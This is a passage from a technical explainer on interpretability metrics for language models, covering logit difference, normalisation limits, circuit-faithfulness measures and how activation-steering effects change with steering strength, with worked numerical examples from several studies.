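Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution, which does not depend on the baseline as long as $S$ stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component can easily change $d$ by a fixed amount, but cannot easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 0.20. To do either, it would have to adjust its output to the outputs of all the other components.

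The argument for the logit difference covers only direct effects. A patch in an early layer also changes what later components write to the residual stream, and those changes pass through attention softmaxes and neurons that can saturate. Heimersheim and Nanda accept that their reasoning fails where a component's output depends on the logit difference already in the residual stream.

### The limit set by the final normalisation

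The scale factor $S$ isn't constant either, because it is proportional to the length of $h$. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the resulting geometry. Virtually all widely used language models have a final normalisation layer, which puts every activation on the surface of a sphere. The unembedding then stretches and rotates that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. A model's logits always lie on its ellipse, so Finlayson and colleagues could use it to identify which model had produced an output.

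An ellipse has a finite size, so the logit difference is bounded too. If the residual stream consists of $n$ numbers, then $S = \lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. Substituting this into the formula for $d$ gives

$$d = \sqrt{n}\,\lVert u \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $u$. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so $d$ can never pass $\sqrt{n}\,\lVert u \rVert$, however much the components write in favour of the correct answer. A steering vector runs into a similar limit at very large strengths.

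Suppose the limit for "Mary" against "John" is 30 logits, and a component writes exactly along $u$, by an amount that would add 3 to $d$ if $S$ were fixed. It adds 2.9 when $d$ starts at 3, but just under 1 when $d$ starts at 24 and the stream has the same length. The logit difference therefore saturates, but much later than probability, which in a two-way choice has already reached 0.95 at $d = 3$.

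A component can also change $d$ without writing anything about either name. If it adds a vector half as long as $h$, at right angles to both $h$ and $u$, the stream becomes 12% longer and $d$ falls from 3 to 2.7.

Rushing and Nanda observed this kind of rescaling in Pythia-160M. They ablated a head in the last layer, where only the normalisation could compensate. When they replaced the head's output with zeros, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head's direct effect had been to raise it. For another head in the same layer, they looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale factor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

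Freezing the normalisation scale $S$, which Rushing and Nanda suggest for ablations, also shows whether rescaling contributes to a patch's effect. Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation when searching for backup heads and got a sharper signal, so rescaling had not created that signal. However, a run with a frozen $S$ no longer produces the model's real output, so it is useful for checking the original result but can't replace it.

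### How the logit difference can mislead

#### Patches that only damage the model

Suppose a denoising patch damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit. In the Colosseum example, $d$ is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. The damaged run has $d = 0$, so the patch gets a normalised effect of 0.5, as if it had restored half of the behaviour. The probability of "Rome" would be only 0.00002, given GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

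Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so any patch that pushes the output towards uniform lowers the wrong answer's logit and raises the logit difference $d$. They recommend looking at the two answers separately. If the log-probability of "Paris" has fallen but that of "Rome" has not risen, the patch has removed the wrong answer without restoring the right one.

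A patch that makes $d$ clearly positive has probably carried information about the right answer, unless the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris" by default. This is because flattening the output can raise $d$ to 0 but not past it. Using each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one cancels any default preference.

#### Changes to other tokens

The logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model answer with a name but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John", so $d$ excludes its effect. The disadvantage is that "Mary" can lead "John" by 10 logits while the model's top answer is "the".

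Reporting the combined probability of the two answers alongside $d$ would reveal this. A paper could also report the log-odds of the right answer against the rest of the vocabulary, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which have no floor or ceiling apart from the one set by the normalisation. The patch in the Colosseum example has a normalised effect of 0.75 by logit difference and 0.84 by these log-odds. The second figure is higher because "the", whose logit the patch did not change, is the main alternative to "Rome" in both the clean and the patched run.

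#### Recovery above 100%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit in several ways. They calculated recovery by measuring $d$ with everything outside the circuit ablated and dividing it by the full model's $d$. Wang and colleagues had replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with their averages and reported a recovery of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median recovery was well over 100%. They consider this version the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model.

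Leaving out harmful components can produce such a score. Suppose a model's helpful components add 8 to $d$ and its harmful ones subtract 4, so that $d = 4$. A circuit with only the helpful components has a recovery of 200%. If it includes only half of their contribution, its recovery is exactly 100%, and it looks complete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

Averages can hide errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with recoveries of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's $d$ is close to zero. Recovery varied by as much as 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gave a much higher result than dividing the circuit's mean $d$ by the model's mean $d$, as Wang and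 colleagues had done.

A better check is to measure how far the circuit's $d$ is from the full model's $d$ on each prompt, counting overshooting as an error. Testing the circuit with and without any known negative components also helps.

*A Implies B* (2024) reports a recovery of 94% for a circuit of 13 attention heads in Gemma 2 9B. The model had to solve small logic problems, such as finding the truth value of C from "A or B implies C" and a few facts. Removing any one of four groups of heads lowered this recovery ratio to between 0.17 and −1.11 (an empty circuit scores −1), so the circuit needs all four groups. These removals do not show whether the 94% also depends on leaving out heads that push the model away from the correct answer.

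#### Different logit scales

A given logit difference means the same odds in every model (a difference of 3 is always about 20 to 1), but a single logit has no fixed meaning because logit scales often differ between models.

They also differ between contexts in the same model. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) sorts the logits from highest to lowest and finds that the logit at rank $r$ is approximately

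$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \log r,$$

where $\mu$ depends on the context and $\alpha$ (here not the steering strength) is the slope. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curves from 1,000 contexts lined up closely after each was normalised separately. If $\alpha = 1$, adding 3 to a token's logit is enough to lift it from rank 20 to the top. If $\alpha = 2$, the same 3 logits only lift it from rank 4 or 5.

How much a given change in $d$ matters also depends on the starting value of $d$. A loss of 3 logits would remove most of GPT-2 small's average lead of 3.56 on IOI, but less than half of GPT-2 XL's average lead of 6.85 on the factual prompts. The normalised patching effect is easier to compare, but the gap between the clean and corrupted runs should appear next to it, because a small gap can make a trivial change look large.

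### Other output metrics

The table compares the alternatives, partly following a similar comparison by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Metric | Where it flattens | Counts other tokens | Can improve when a patch damages the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | near the normalisation limit | no | yes |
| Raw logit of the answer | near the normalisation limit | no | possibly |
| Log-probability | near $p = 1$ | yes | usually not |
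| Probability | near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ | yes | usually not |
| KL divergence from the clean run | near the clean run | yes | usually not |
| Accuracy | everywhere except where the top answer changes | depends on the scoring rule | usually not |

The raw logit does not require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but it also changes when the logits of all tokens shift by the same amount. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest subtracting the mean logit, which removes such shifts.

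Log-probability automatically corrects for shared shifts and is a good check for damage, but it cannot distinguish a component that raises only "Mary" from one that raises both names. It also rises when a component lowers the logits of other leading tokens, which may be a different mechanism from raising the correct token's logit.

#### KL divergence

KL divergence has no upper limit, but it can flatten at the same ceiling as log-probability. Let $p$ be the clean run's probability for its top answer and $q$ the patched run's probability for the same answer. The KL divergence is

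$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + \sum_{\text{other tokens}} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If the clean run is nearly certain, $p$ is close to 1 and the weights $p_i$ of all other tokens add up to almost nothing. The sum of those tokens' terms is then negligible, unless the patched run makes one of them extraordinarily unlikely. This leaves $\log(1/q) = -\log q$, the patched run's log-probability with the sign reversed.

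The next table shows this for a two-way choice in which the clean run has $d = 6$, so $p = 0.9975$.

| Patched $d$ | Change in $d$ | $-\log q$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| 0 | −6 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| −2 | −8 | 2.127 | 2.105 |
| −6 | −12 | 6.002 | 5.970 |

Lowering the logit difference by 2 adds 0.011 to the KL divergence, while increasing the drop from 6 to 8 adds 1.43. For very small changes in a two-way choice, KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)(\Delta d)^2$. Without the factor of ½, this expression underlies Gong and colleagues' ranking of backup heads.

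The ceiling is less of a problem on IOI, where GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49% over the whole vocabulary. KL divergence there also reflects changes among all the other tokens, including those unrelated to the task. But it increases with any departure from the clean run, so a circuit cannot improve its score by leaving out harmful components and overshooting the clean run.

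#### Measurements inside the model

A researcher can also measure something inside the model instead of its output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring a name mover head's attention to the indirect object, the activation of an important neuron, or the projection of an activation onto a probe, which is a direction trained to detect some piece of information. These measurements can reveal which components control a particular head, even if later layers compensate for the change before it reaches the output.

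In *A Implies B*, one head in Gemma 2 9B puts more than 85% of its attention, on average, on the conclusion of the rule that the question is about. This supports the claim that the head locates the rule. But an attention weight cannot exceed 100%, so it barely changes when the head's preference gets even stronger. The attention score before softmax does not have this ceiling. A probe projection has no fixed ceiling either, but it may reflect information that the model never uses, so a change in it still has to be checked against the model's output.

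### When is accuracy the right metric?

The case for $d$ applies when the researcher wants to know how much each component contributes. Accuracy is a more direct measure of whether a patch changed the model's behaviour. A model that always outputs its top token produces the same next token at $d = 6$ and at $d = 12$, provided that no third token has a higher logit. A patch that doubles the logit difference from 6 to 12 would then change the model's computation without changing the token a user sees.

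Whether a small change near the ceiling matters depends on the application. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds. On a quiz about capital cities, this prevents about one mistake in 1,100 questions, which may well be irrelevant. If the remaining 0.1% are replies with dangerous instructions, the same change reduces them from 10,000 to 1,000 in 10 million conversations. The log-odds are identical in both cases, so a researcher cannot use them to decide which case matters.

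The mean logit difference can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with $d = 10$ on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and complies with $d = -1$ on the last. An intervention that adds 5 on the 999 prompts and nothing on the last raises the mean by almost 5 without preventing the failure. An intervention that adds 2 on the last prompt alone prevents the failure but raises the mean by only 0.002. For rare harmful outputs, the lowest values of $d$ matter more than the average.

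### Restoring headroom

A researcher who needs a bounded score can often move the baseline away from its limit. In patching, the choice of corruption sets the baseline. If every IOI prompt had the average baseline that Zhang and Nanda measured, the slope $p(1-p)$ would be 0.113 with noise on the second "John", 0.029 with "Mary" in its place, and 0.0005 with three unrelated names. A small change in log-odds would change the probability about four times as much with noise as with "Mary", and over 200 times as much as with unrelated names.

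Noise gives the most headroom here, but it also disrupts the model. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that direct the name movers. This fully recovered the normalised logit difference when they had replaced the name (1.04), but only about half of it when they had used noise (0.49). They recommend replacing tokens whenever possible.

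An ordinary sentence can also give a baseline near the middle. Heimersheim and Nanda list a corruption that replaces the second "John" with a new name, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to". Neither "John" nor "Mary" appears twice, so the sentence doesn't clearly favour either name, and $d$ should be close to 0. In a two-way choice, the probability then starts near 0.5, where it is most sensitive to changes in $d$ and can move in both directions. This baseline also reduces the problem of damage, because it has no strong wrong answer that a patch could remove just by flattening the output.

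However, different corruptions test different things. Replacing "John" with "Mary" tests how the model represents which name is the indirect object, while replacing "John" with "Alice" tests how it uses the fact that a name is repeated. Miller and colleagues show why the choice matters using a tiny transformer built to run a known program, which calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which the program needs but which is the same for every prompt. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but patching it from another prompt changes nothing, so whether the connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the corruption.

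Ablations involve the same choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation and repeats its main experiments using averages over corrupted prompts instead, to see whether the findings hold. If two corruptions with different baselines produce the same ranking of components, a floor or ceiling is less likely to explain that ranking.

Patching in the other direction can restore headroom without a new prompt. Denoising the negative head 11.10 lowered the right name's probability by only 0.022. Disrupting the head in a clean run, where that probability averages 0.49, should raise it. If the disruption raised the log-odds by 1.3, about as much as the denoising patch lowered them, the probability would rise to 0.78, a change 13 times as large.

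Noising and denoising can still disagree if the components form an AND or OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda find that denoising is typically less sensitive, and advise using prompts that differ in only a few details to make it more sensitive. Switching direction doesn't help if the clean run is also near its ceiling. If the correct name already has a probability of 0.999, disrupting a negative head can add at most 0.001, so the researcher needs either a harder prompt or the logit difference.

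## How does a steering effect change with its strength?

As the steering strength $\alpha$ grows, a prompt can move along the whole sigmoid from floor to ceiling, so the same vector can look weak at one strength and saturated at another. The simplest account of this curve is that each unit of $\alpha$ adds the same amount to the log-odds, and experiments support this at moderate strengths. At very large strengths, the log-odds level off too, because the model's output itself stops changing.

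### The linear account

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, derives the straight line from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

1. The activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, $h = \sum_i \beta_i d_i$. The weight $\beta_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another.
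2. A linear classifier can read the log-odds of concept $i$ from $h$. If the classifier's weights point along $d_i$, the other concepts contribute almost nothing, and the log-odds are $\beta_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 + b$ for some constant $b$.
3. Adding $\alpha d_i$ to the activation raises $\beta_i$ by $\alpha$ and leaves the other weights alone.

Writing $a$ for $\lVert d_i \rVert^2$, the steered log-odds are

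$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\beta_i + b + a\alpha.$$

The slope $a$ is the same for every prompt, so prompts differ only in where they start. If $a = 2$, a prompt with log-odds of −4 reaches a probability of 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$, and a prompt with log-odds of −8 reaches it at $\alpha = 4$. Their probabilities follow the same S-shaped curve, with the second shifted 2 units to the right along the $\alpha$ axis.

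The derivation treats the classifier's reading in a middle layer as the model's own probability of giving the matching answer, although all the later layers come in between. The straight line is exact only for the classifier. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses this exactness to choose a strength for each prompt. If the classifier has weights $\omega$ and reads log-odds of $g$ before steering, a unit vector along $\omega$ brings the reading to a target probability $p_0$ at

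$$\alpha = \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - g}{\lVert \omega \rVert}.$$

For $g = -2$, $\lVert \omega \rVert = 0.5$ and a target of 0.9, the strength is 8.4. The rule applies no steering if the classifier's reading is already above the target. It guarantees that the reading reaches the target, but not what the model then writes.

### Yes-or-no questions about personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the linear account on Llama 3.1 8B by asking "Is the following statement something you would say?" They used 1,000 statements for each of five personas, such as psychopathy and narcissism. "Yes" was the persona's answer to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. They also put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt, all answered as the persona would. These examples push the model towards the persona as well, so the full equation has a term for their number $N$:

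$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^k.$$

Here $b$ now stands for the starting log-odds, and $k$ is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. For each persona, they fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $k$ to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 strengths and 25 example counts. They also left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the averages they had left out.

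| Model and task | Correlation of predicted and measured probabilities |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B, personas | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits the model already favours | 0.87 |

These correlations are impressive, but they are better evidence for the S shape than for the straight line. Predicting log-odds of 5 when the true value is 8 gives a probability that is off by only 0.006, and many of the averages were close to 1 because the models adopted the personas after a few examples. Some of the agreement also comes from the effect of $N$ rather than $\alpha$.

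The fits also describe averages over 100 random prompts, and an average of sigmoids is flatter than the individual sigmoids. If half of the prompts start at log-odds of −3 and half at 3, the average curve is less than a fifth as steep at its centre as each prompt's curve is at its own centre. The fitted $a$ can therefore understate how strongly the vector acts on a single prompt.

The sigmoid held only for steering strengths from −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers of each model, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

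Plotting the log-odds themselves is a more direct test. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each prompt with two answers, one expressing a concept and one expressing its opposite, and measured the difference between their log-probabilities. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this difference typically changed in a straight line at small strengths, then bent, and finally went flat. Because the difference has no built-in ceiling, a bounded score cannot explain the flattening. The curves had the same three stages when they scaled a learned change to the model's weights instead of a steering vector.

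Xu and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of the two answers, as a measure of whether the model still produces a sensible reply. It peaked near $\alpha = 0$ and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The measure is rough because it counts every other reply as a failure, including good answers in different words. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong steering moves activations out of the region the model learned to handle in training, so later layers no longer decode them reliably.

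### Why most words rise and then fall

The persona questions have two possible answers, but free text has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, works out what happens to each of them in a simplified model with strong assumptions:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and all the tokens in a context belong to the same concept. The authors' example is a vocabulary of nine letters, divided into lower-case, upper-case and Greek.
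- A token's probability depends only on whether it shares the context's concept, and it is higher if it does.
- The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention or normalisation, and it has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

Real contexts mix concepts, and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words, as the authors acknowledge. In return, the model can be solved exactly. Steering with a difference of means adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the logit of token $z$, where $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in the contrasting contexts. The steered probability is then

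$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

The log-odds between any two tokens are exactly linear in $\alpha$, as in the persona model. The probability of a single token changes in a more complicated way, because it depends on the logits of all the other tokens too. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical prompt with four possible next words and a vector that steers towards joy.

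| $\alpha$ | "ecstatic" ($M = 3$) | "happy" ($M = 2$) | "fine" ($M = 0$) | "tired" ($M = -1$) | Both joy words | Log-odds of joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.349 | 0.051 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.143 | 0.630 | 0.222 | 0.147 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.330 | 0.537 | 0.115 | 0.348 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.722 | 0.159 | 0.012 | 0.829 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.280 | 0.698 | 0.021 | 0.001 | 0.979 | 3.8 |
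| 5 | 0.748 | 0.252 | 0.0001 | 0.000 | 0.9999 | 8.9 |

A token's probability grows while its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the model's current output. Steering raises that average by moving probability towards tokens with a high $M$. "Fine" peaks near $\alpha = 0.4$ and "happy" near $\alpha = 2.4$, while "ecstatic", which has the highest $M$, never falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability has a single peak, except that tokens with the highest $M$ always rise and those with the lowest always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at smaller strengths than tokens inside it.

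Scoring a vector by one target word can make it seem to lose its effect as steering strength increases. Between $\alpha = 3$ and $\alpha = 5$, the probability of "happy" falls from 0.70 to 0.25, even though joy words as a group become more likely.

#### The whole concept

The total probability of the target concept always rises with $\alpha$ in this model. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average $M$ of the target tokens minus the average $M of all other tokens, with both averages weighted by current probability. In the table, this rate stays between 2.2 and about 2.5 per unit of $\alpha$, so the log-odds increase almost linearly.

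Taimeskhanov and colleagues express the result as a tanh curve, which is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. For a concept with $|C|$ tokens, the average gain per token is

$$\frac{1}{2|C|}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{\nu(\alpha)+r}{2}\right) - \tanh\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the concept's log-odds before steering and $\nu(\alpha)$ is the amount that steering has added. Any probability can take this form if $\nu$ is free to have any shape. The theorem has content because $\nu$ must keep rising for the target concept, and cannot rise faster than the gap between the highest and lowest $M$.

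#### The cost

Steering also raises the model's cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. Near $\alpha = 0$ it increases by

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V\alpha^2,$$

where $V$ is the variance of $M$ across the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its own data. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. For the four-word prompt, cross-entropy rises by 0.011 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and by 0.046 at $\alpha = 0.4$. Over the same two steps, the probability of a joy word goes from 0.051 to 0.079 and then to 0.121. Weak steering is cheap for what it achieves.

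### When the prompt stops mattering

In the simplified model, the logits can grow forever. In a real transformer, the final normalisation that bounds the logit difference also limits steering, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues show. With steering at one layer, the stream at the end of the model is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha),$$

where $h$ is the original stream at the steered layer and $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input before using it, so its output cannot grow without bound, however large $\alpha$ becomes. Eventually $\alpha v$ dwarfs both other terms. Only its direction survives the final normalisation, so the logits approach the unembedding of the normalised $v$. The prompt affects only $h$ and $R(\alpha)$, so it no longer has any influence on the output.

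Suppose the normalisation limits the logit difference $d$ to 30, and the steering vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that separates the two answers. One prompt starts at $d = 6$ and another at $d = -6$, and both overlap with the vector only along that direction. The table omits $R(\alpha)$ and gives $\alpha$ as a multiple of the stream's original length.

| $\alpha$ | $d$, first prompt | $d$, second prompt | Gap in $d$ | Gap in $p$ |
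|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −6.0 | 12.0 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.9 | below 0.000001 |
| 100 | 15.04 | 14.95 | 0.09 | below 0.000001 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the two prompts' probabilities are nearly identical, but their logit differences $d$ are still 7.5 apart. This is metric saturation, and switching from probability to $d$ solves it. At $\alpha = 100$, the gap in $d$ has almost disappeared too. The two prompts now produce nearly the same output distribution, so no score calculated from the output can separate them, and the only remedy is a smaller $\alpha$.

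In the persona experiments, Bigelow and colleagues found that the average probability of the persona's answer went to 0.5 at the largest strengths, even with many examples in the prompt. This average could come from a model that no longer responds to the question, as well as from one that is undecided between "Yes" and "No". A model that ignored the statement and always gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 would also average 0.5, because "Yes" is the persona's answer for half of the statements and "No" for the other half.

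#### How strong is very strong?

The value of $\alpha$ at which this region starts depends on the length of $v$ relative to that of the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* notes that a fixed $\alpha$ can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It therefore expresses $\alpha$ as a fraction of the activation's length and tests values from 0 to 1.

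Scaling steering strength with the length of the residual stream may not make layers fully comparable. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which scaled strength this way, the length was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. In a 9-billion-parameter model, most features at a late layer needed coefficients larger than any tested.

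Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model still works, meaning that a few tokens don't take all the probability and the output still depends on the prompt. They then suggest searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the concept without raising cross-entropy by more than a set limit.

#### Differences between items can vanish earlier

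Strong steering can also erase differences between items when the limit is far away. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) studied implied meanings, such as "some" strongly suggesting "not all", while "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho took activations from four models for sentences with 121 such word pairs and moved them towards the implied reading. An item counted as changed if the result was closer to a sentence like "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun" than to one like "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun".

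When every pair was steered at the same strength, the share of implied readings rose sharply almost everywhere, and the original order of the pairs disappeared (the rank correlation with the unsteered results was between −0.02 and 0.05). This share depends on a threshold, as accuracy does, so the underlying similarities may have kept some of the order.

Cho then used stronger steering for pairs that people interpret this way more readily, and the correlation rose to between 0.27 and 0.39. Some of that correlation could come from the assigned strengths rather than from the models. Cho also modified saved activations without running the rest of the model, so the results do not show how the models' answers would change.

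### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For the positive set, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 texts expressing the concept. The negative set was usually 500 texts that the steered model generated from an empty prompt. They added the steering vector at every position of the prompt, usually at a middle layer.

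To check how single tokens rise and fall, they followed the eight most likely tokens at $\alpha = 200$. Most peaked at a lower strength and a few kept rising, as predicted. For joy, the most likely tokens at that strength included "ecstatic" and "laughter". Choosing tokens this way leaves out any that rose early and then disappeared. When they steered at early layers, the tokens that became most likely were less often related to the concept.

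In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around $\alpha = 0$ and levelled off at large strengths in both directions. This plateau supports the limit in which a model's output no longer depends on the prompt, because cross-entropy is constant there.

#### Exceptions to the sigmoid

The results for whole concepts were less consistent. For 12 prompts, the researchers sampled 32 completions at each strength, and Gemma 3 12B labelled whether each one contained the concept. The share of positive labels mostly followed a sigmoid, but in their appendix the researchers call the prediction only "partially verified (more often true than false)".

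One reason is that over some ranges of $\alpha$, the most likely next token was a dash or a full stop, so the model produced degenerate text and the concept became less frequent. The theory does not include this effect, since its target concept becomes more likely at every step.

Errors by the judge can also cause a dip in the curve. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Most of this rise disappeared once the judge had examples of related words that should not count, so the dip was largely a measurement error rather than a change in the model.

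Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, which fits previous findings that steering works poorly there. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy did.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) instead found that the judged strength of a trait rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell towards zero. A minority of traits, mostly involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. The scoring rules may explain part of the disagreement. The judge in the eleven-model tests had to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a model that only repeated "joy" would pass. A judge scoring for a recognisable personality would give the same text a lower score.

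#### Changes that sampling hides

Completions can also fail to show an effect when steering is weak. Suppose steering raises the probability that the next word expresses joy from 0.0001 to 0.001. The log-odds increase by 2.3, as much as when the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The eleven-model tests used 384 completions at each strength. If a researcher samples one word that many times, the expected number of joy words rises only from 0.04 to 0.4. Both samples will most likely contain none, and the curve will look flat.

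Taimeskhanov and colleagues think this may be why earlier work found that some concepts hardly responded to steering. Longer completions give a rare word more chances to appear, and more completions make the estimate more precise, but both take more compute. A researcher who knows which concept words to look for can detect the change without sampling by reading their probabilities directly from the model.

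## Can two steering results be compared at one strength?

A comparison at a single strength can hide a large difference between two steering vectors, because either vector may be on a flat part of its curve. Suppose that steering at strength $\alpha$ gives a behaviour log-odds of $-4 + \alpha$ with vector A and $-4 + 2\alpha$ with vector B. At $\alpha = 10$, the behaviour appears more than 99.7% of the time with either vector, but it reaches 50% at a strength of 2 with B and 4 with A.

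The table compares the success rates at several strengths. The last column divides B's gain over the unsteered rate of 1.8% by A's gain.

| $\alpha$ | Success with A | Success with B | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 98.2% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 88.1% | 99.97% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 99.75% | 99.99999% | 1.0 |

B always does at strength $\alpha$ what A does at $2\alpha$, yet the ratio of their gains runs from 1.0 to 4.8. The log-odds don't have this problem, since B adds twice as much as A at every strength. A researcher who can read the log-odds could therefore compare A and B at one strength, as long as the log-odds stay linear in $\alpha$ for both. Success counts alone would not allow this comparison. In 100 completions at $\alpha = 10$, for example, even A would produce no failures 78% of the time.

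### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists describe a drug by its potency, how little of it is needed for an effect, and its efficacy, how large the effect can become. A sigmoid with adjustable plateaus separates the two for a steering vector:

$$r(\alpha) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + e^{-k(\alpha - m)}}.$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper plateaus, $k$ sets the steepness, and $m$ is the midpoint, or EC50, where the response is halfway between the plateaus. A lower midpoint means higher potency, and a higher upper plateau means higher efficacy. Vectors A and B both have plateaus at 0 and 1, so they have the same efficacy. B's midpoint is 2 and A's is 4, so B is twice as potent.

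Another vector, C, could have B's midpoint and steepness but an upper plateau of 60%. At $\alpha = 2$, C succeeds 30% of the time and A only 12%. At $\alpha = 10$, C has leveled off at 60% and A is above 99%. The two curves cross near $\alpha = 4.4$, so a researcher who tests only one strength will prefer C if that strength is below the crossing and A if it is above.

Potency also depends on the vector's length. If B were A multiplied by 2, their curves would look exactly like those in the example, but B would contain nothing that A lacks. Tan and colleagues faced this problem when they extracted vectors for the same behaviour under different prompts, so they rescaled them to a common length before comparing them.

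### The steerability slope

Many steering studies never reach a plateau, so they cannot fit a midpoint. Tan and colleagues instead measured the mean logit difference $\bar{d}$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the steerability score. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope reduces to

$$S = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, \bar{d}(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_k \alpha_k\, \bar{d}(\alpha_k).$$

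Adding a constant to every logit difference leaves $S$ unchanged, so the score does not depend on the unsteered model's headroom. Vectors A and B score 1 and 2, the correct ratio. Lines fitted to their probabilities over the same strengths would have slopes of 0.023 and 0.077, a ratio of 3.4, because B's probability has begun to rise from the floor while A's has hardly moved.

Tan and colleagues chose the logit difference partly because it is more likely than a probability to change linearly with the activations. Their questions all had two lettered options, and those letters consistently had the two highest logits, so ignoring other tokens lost little information.

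#### Prompts steered the wrong way

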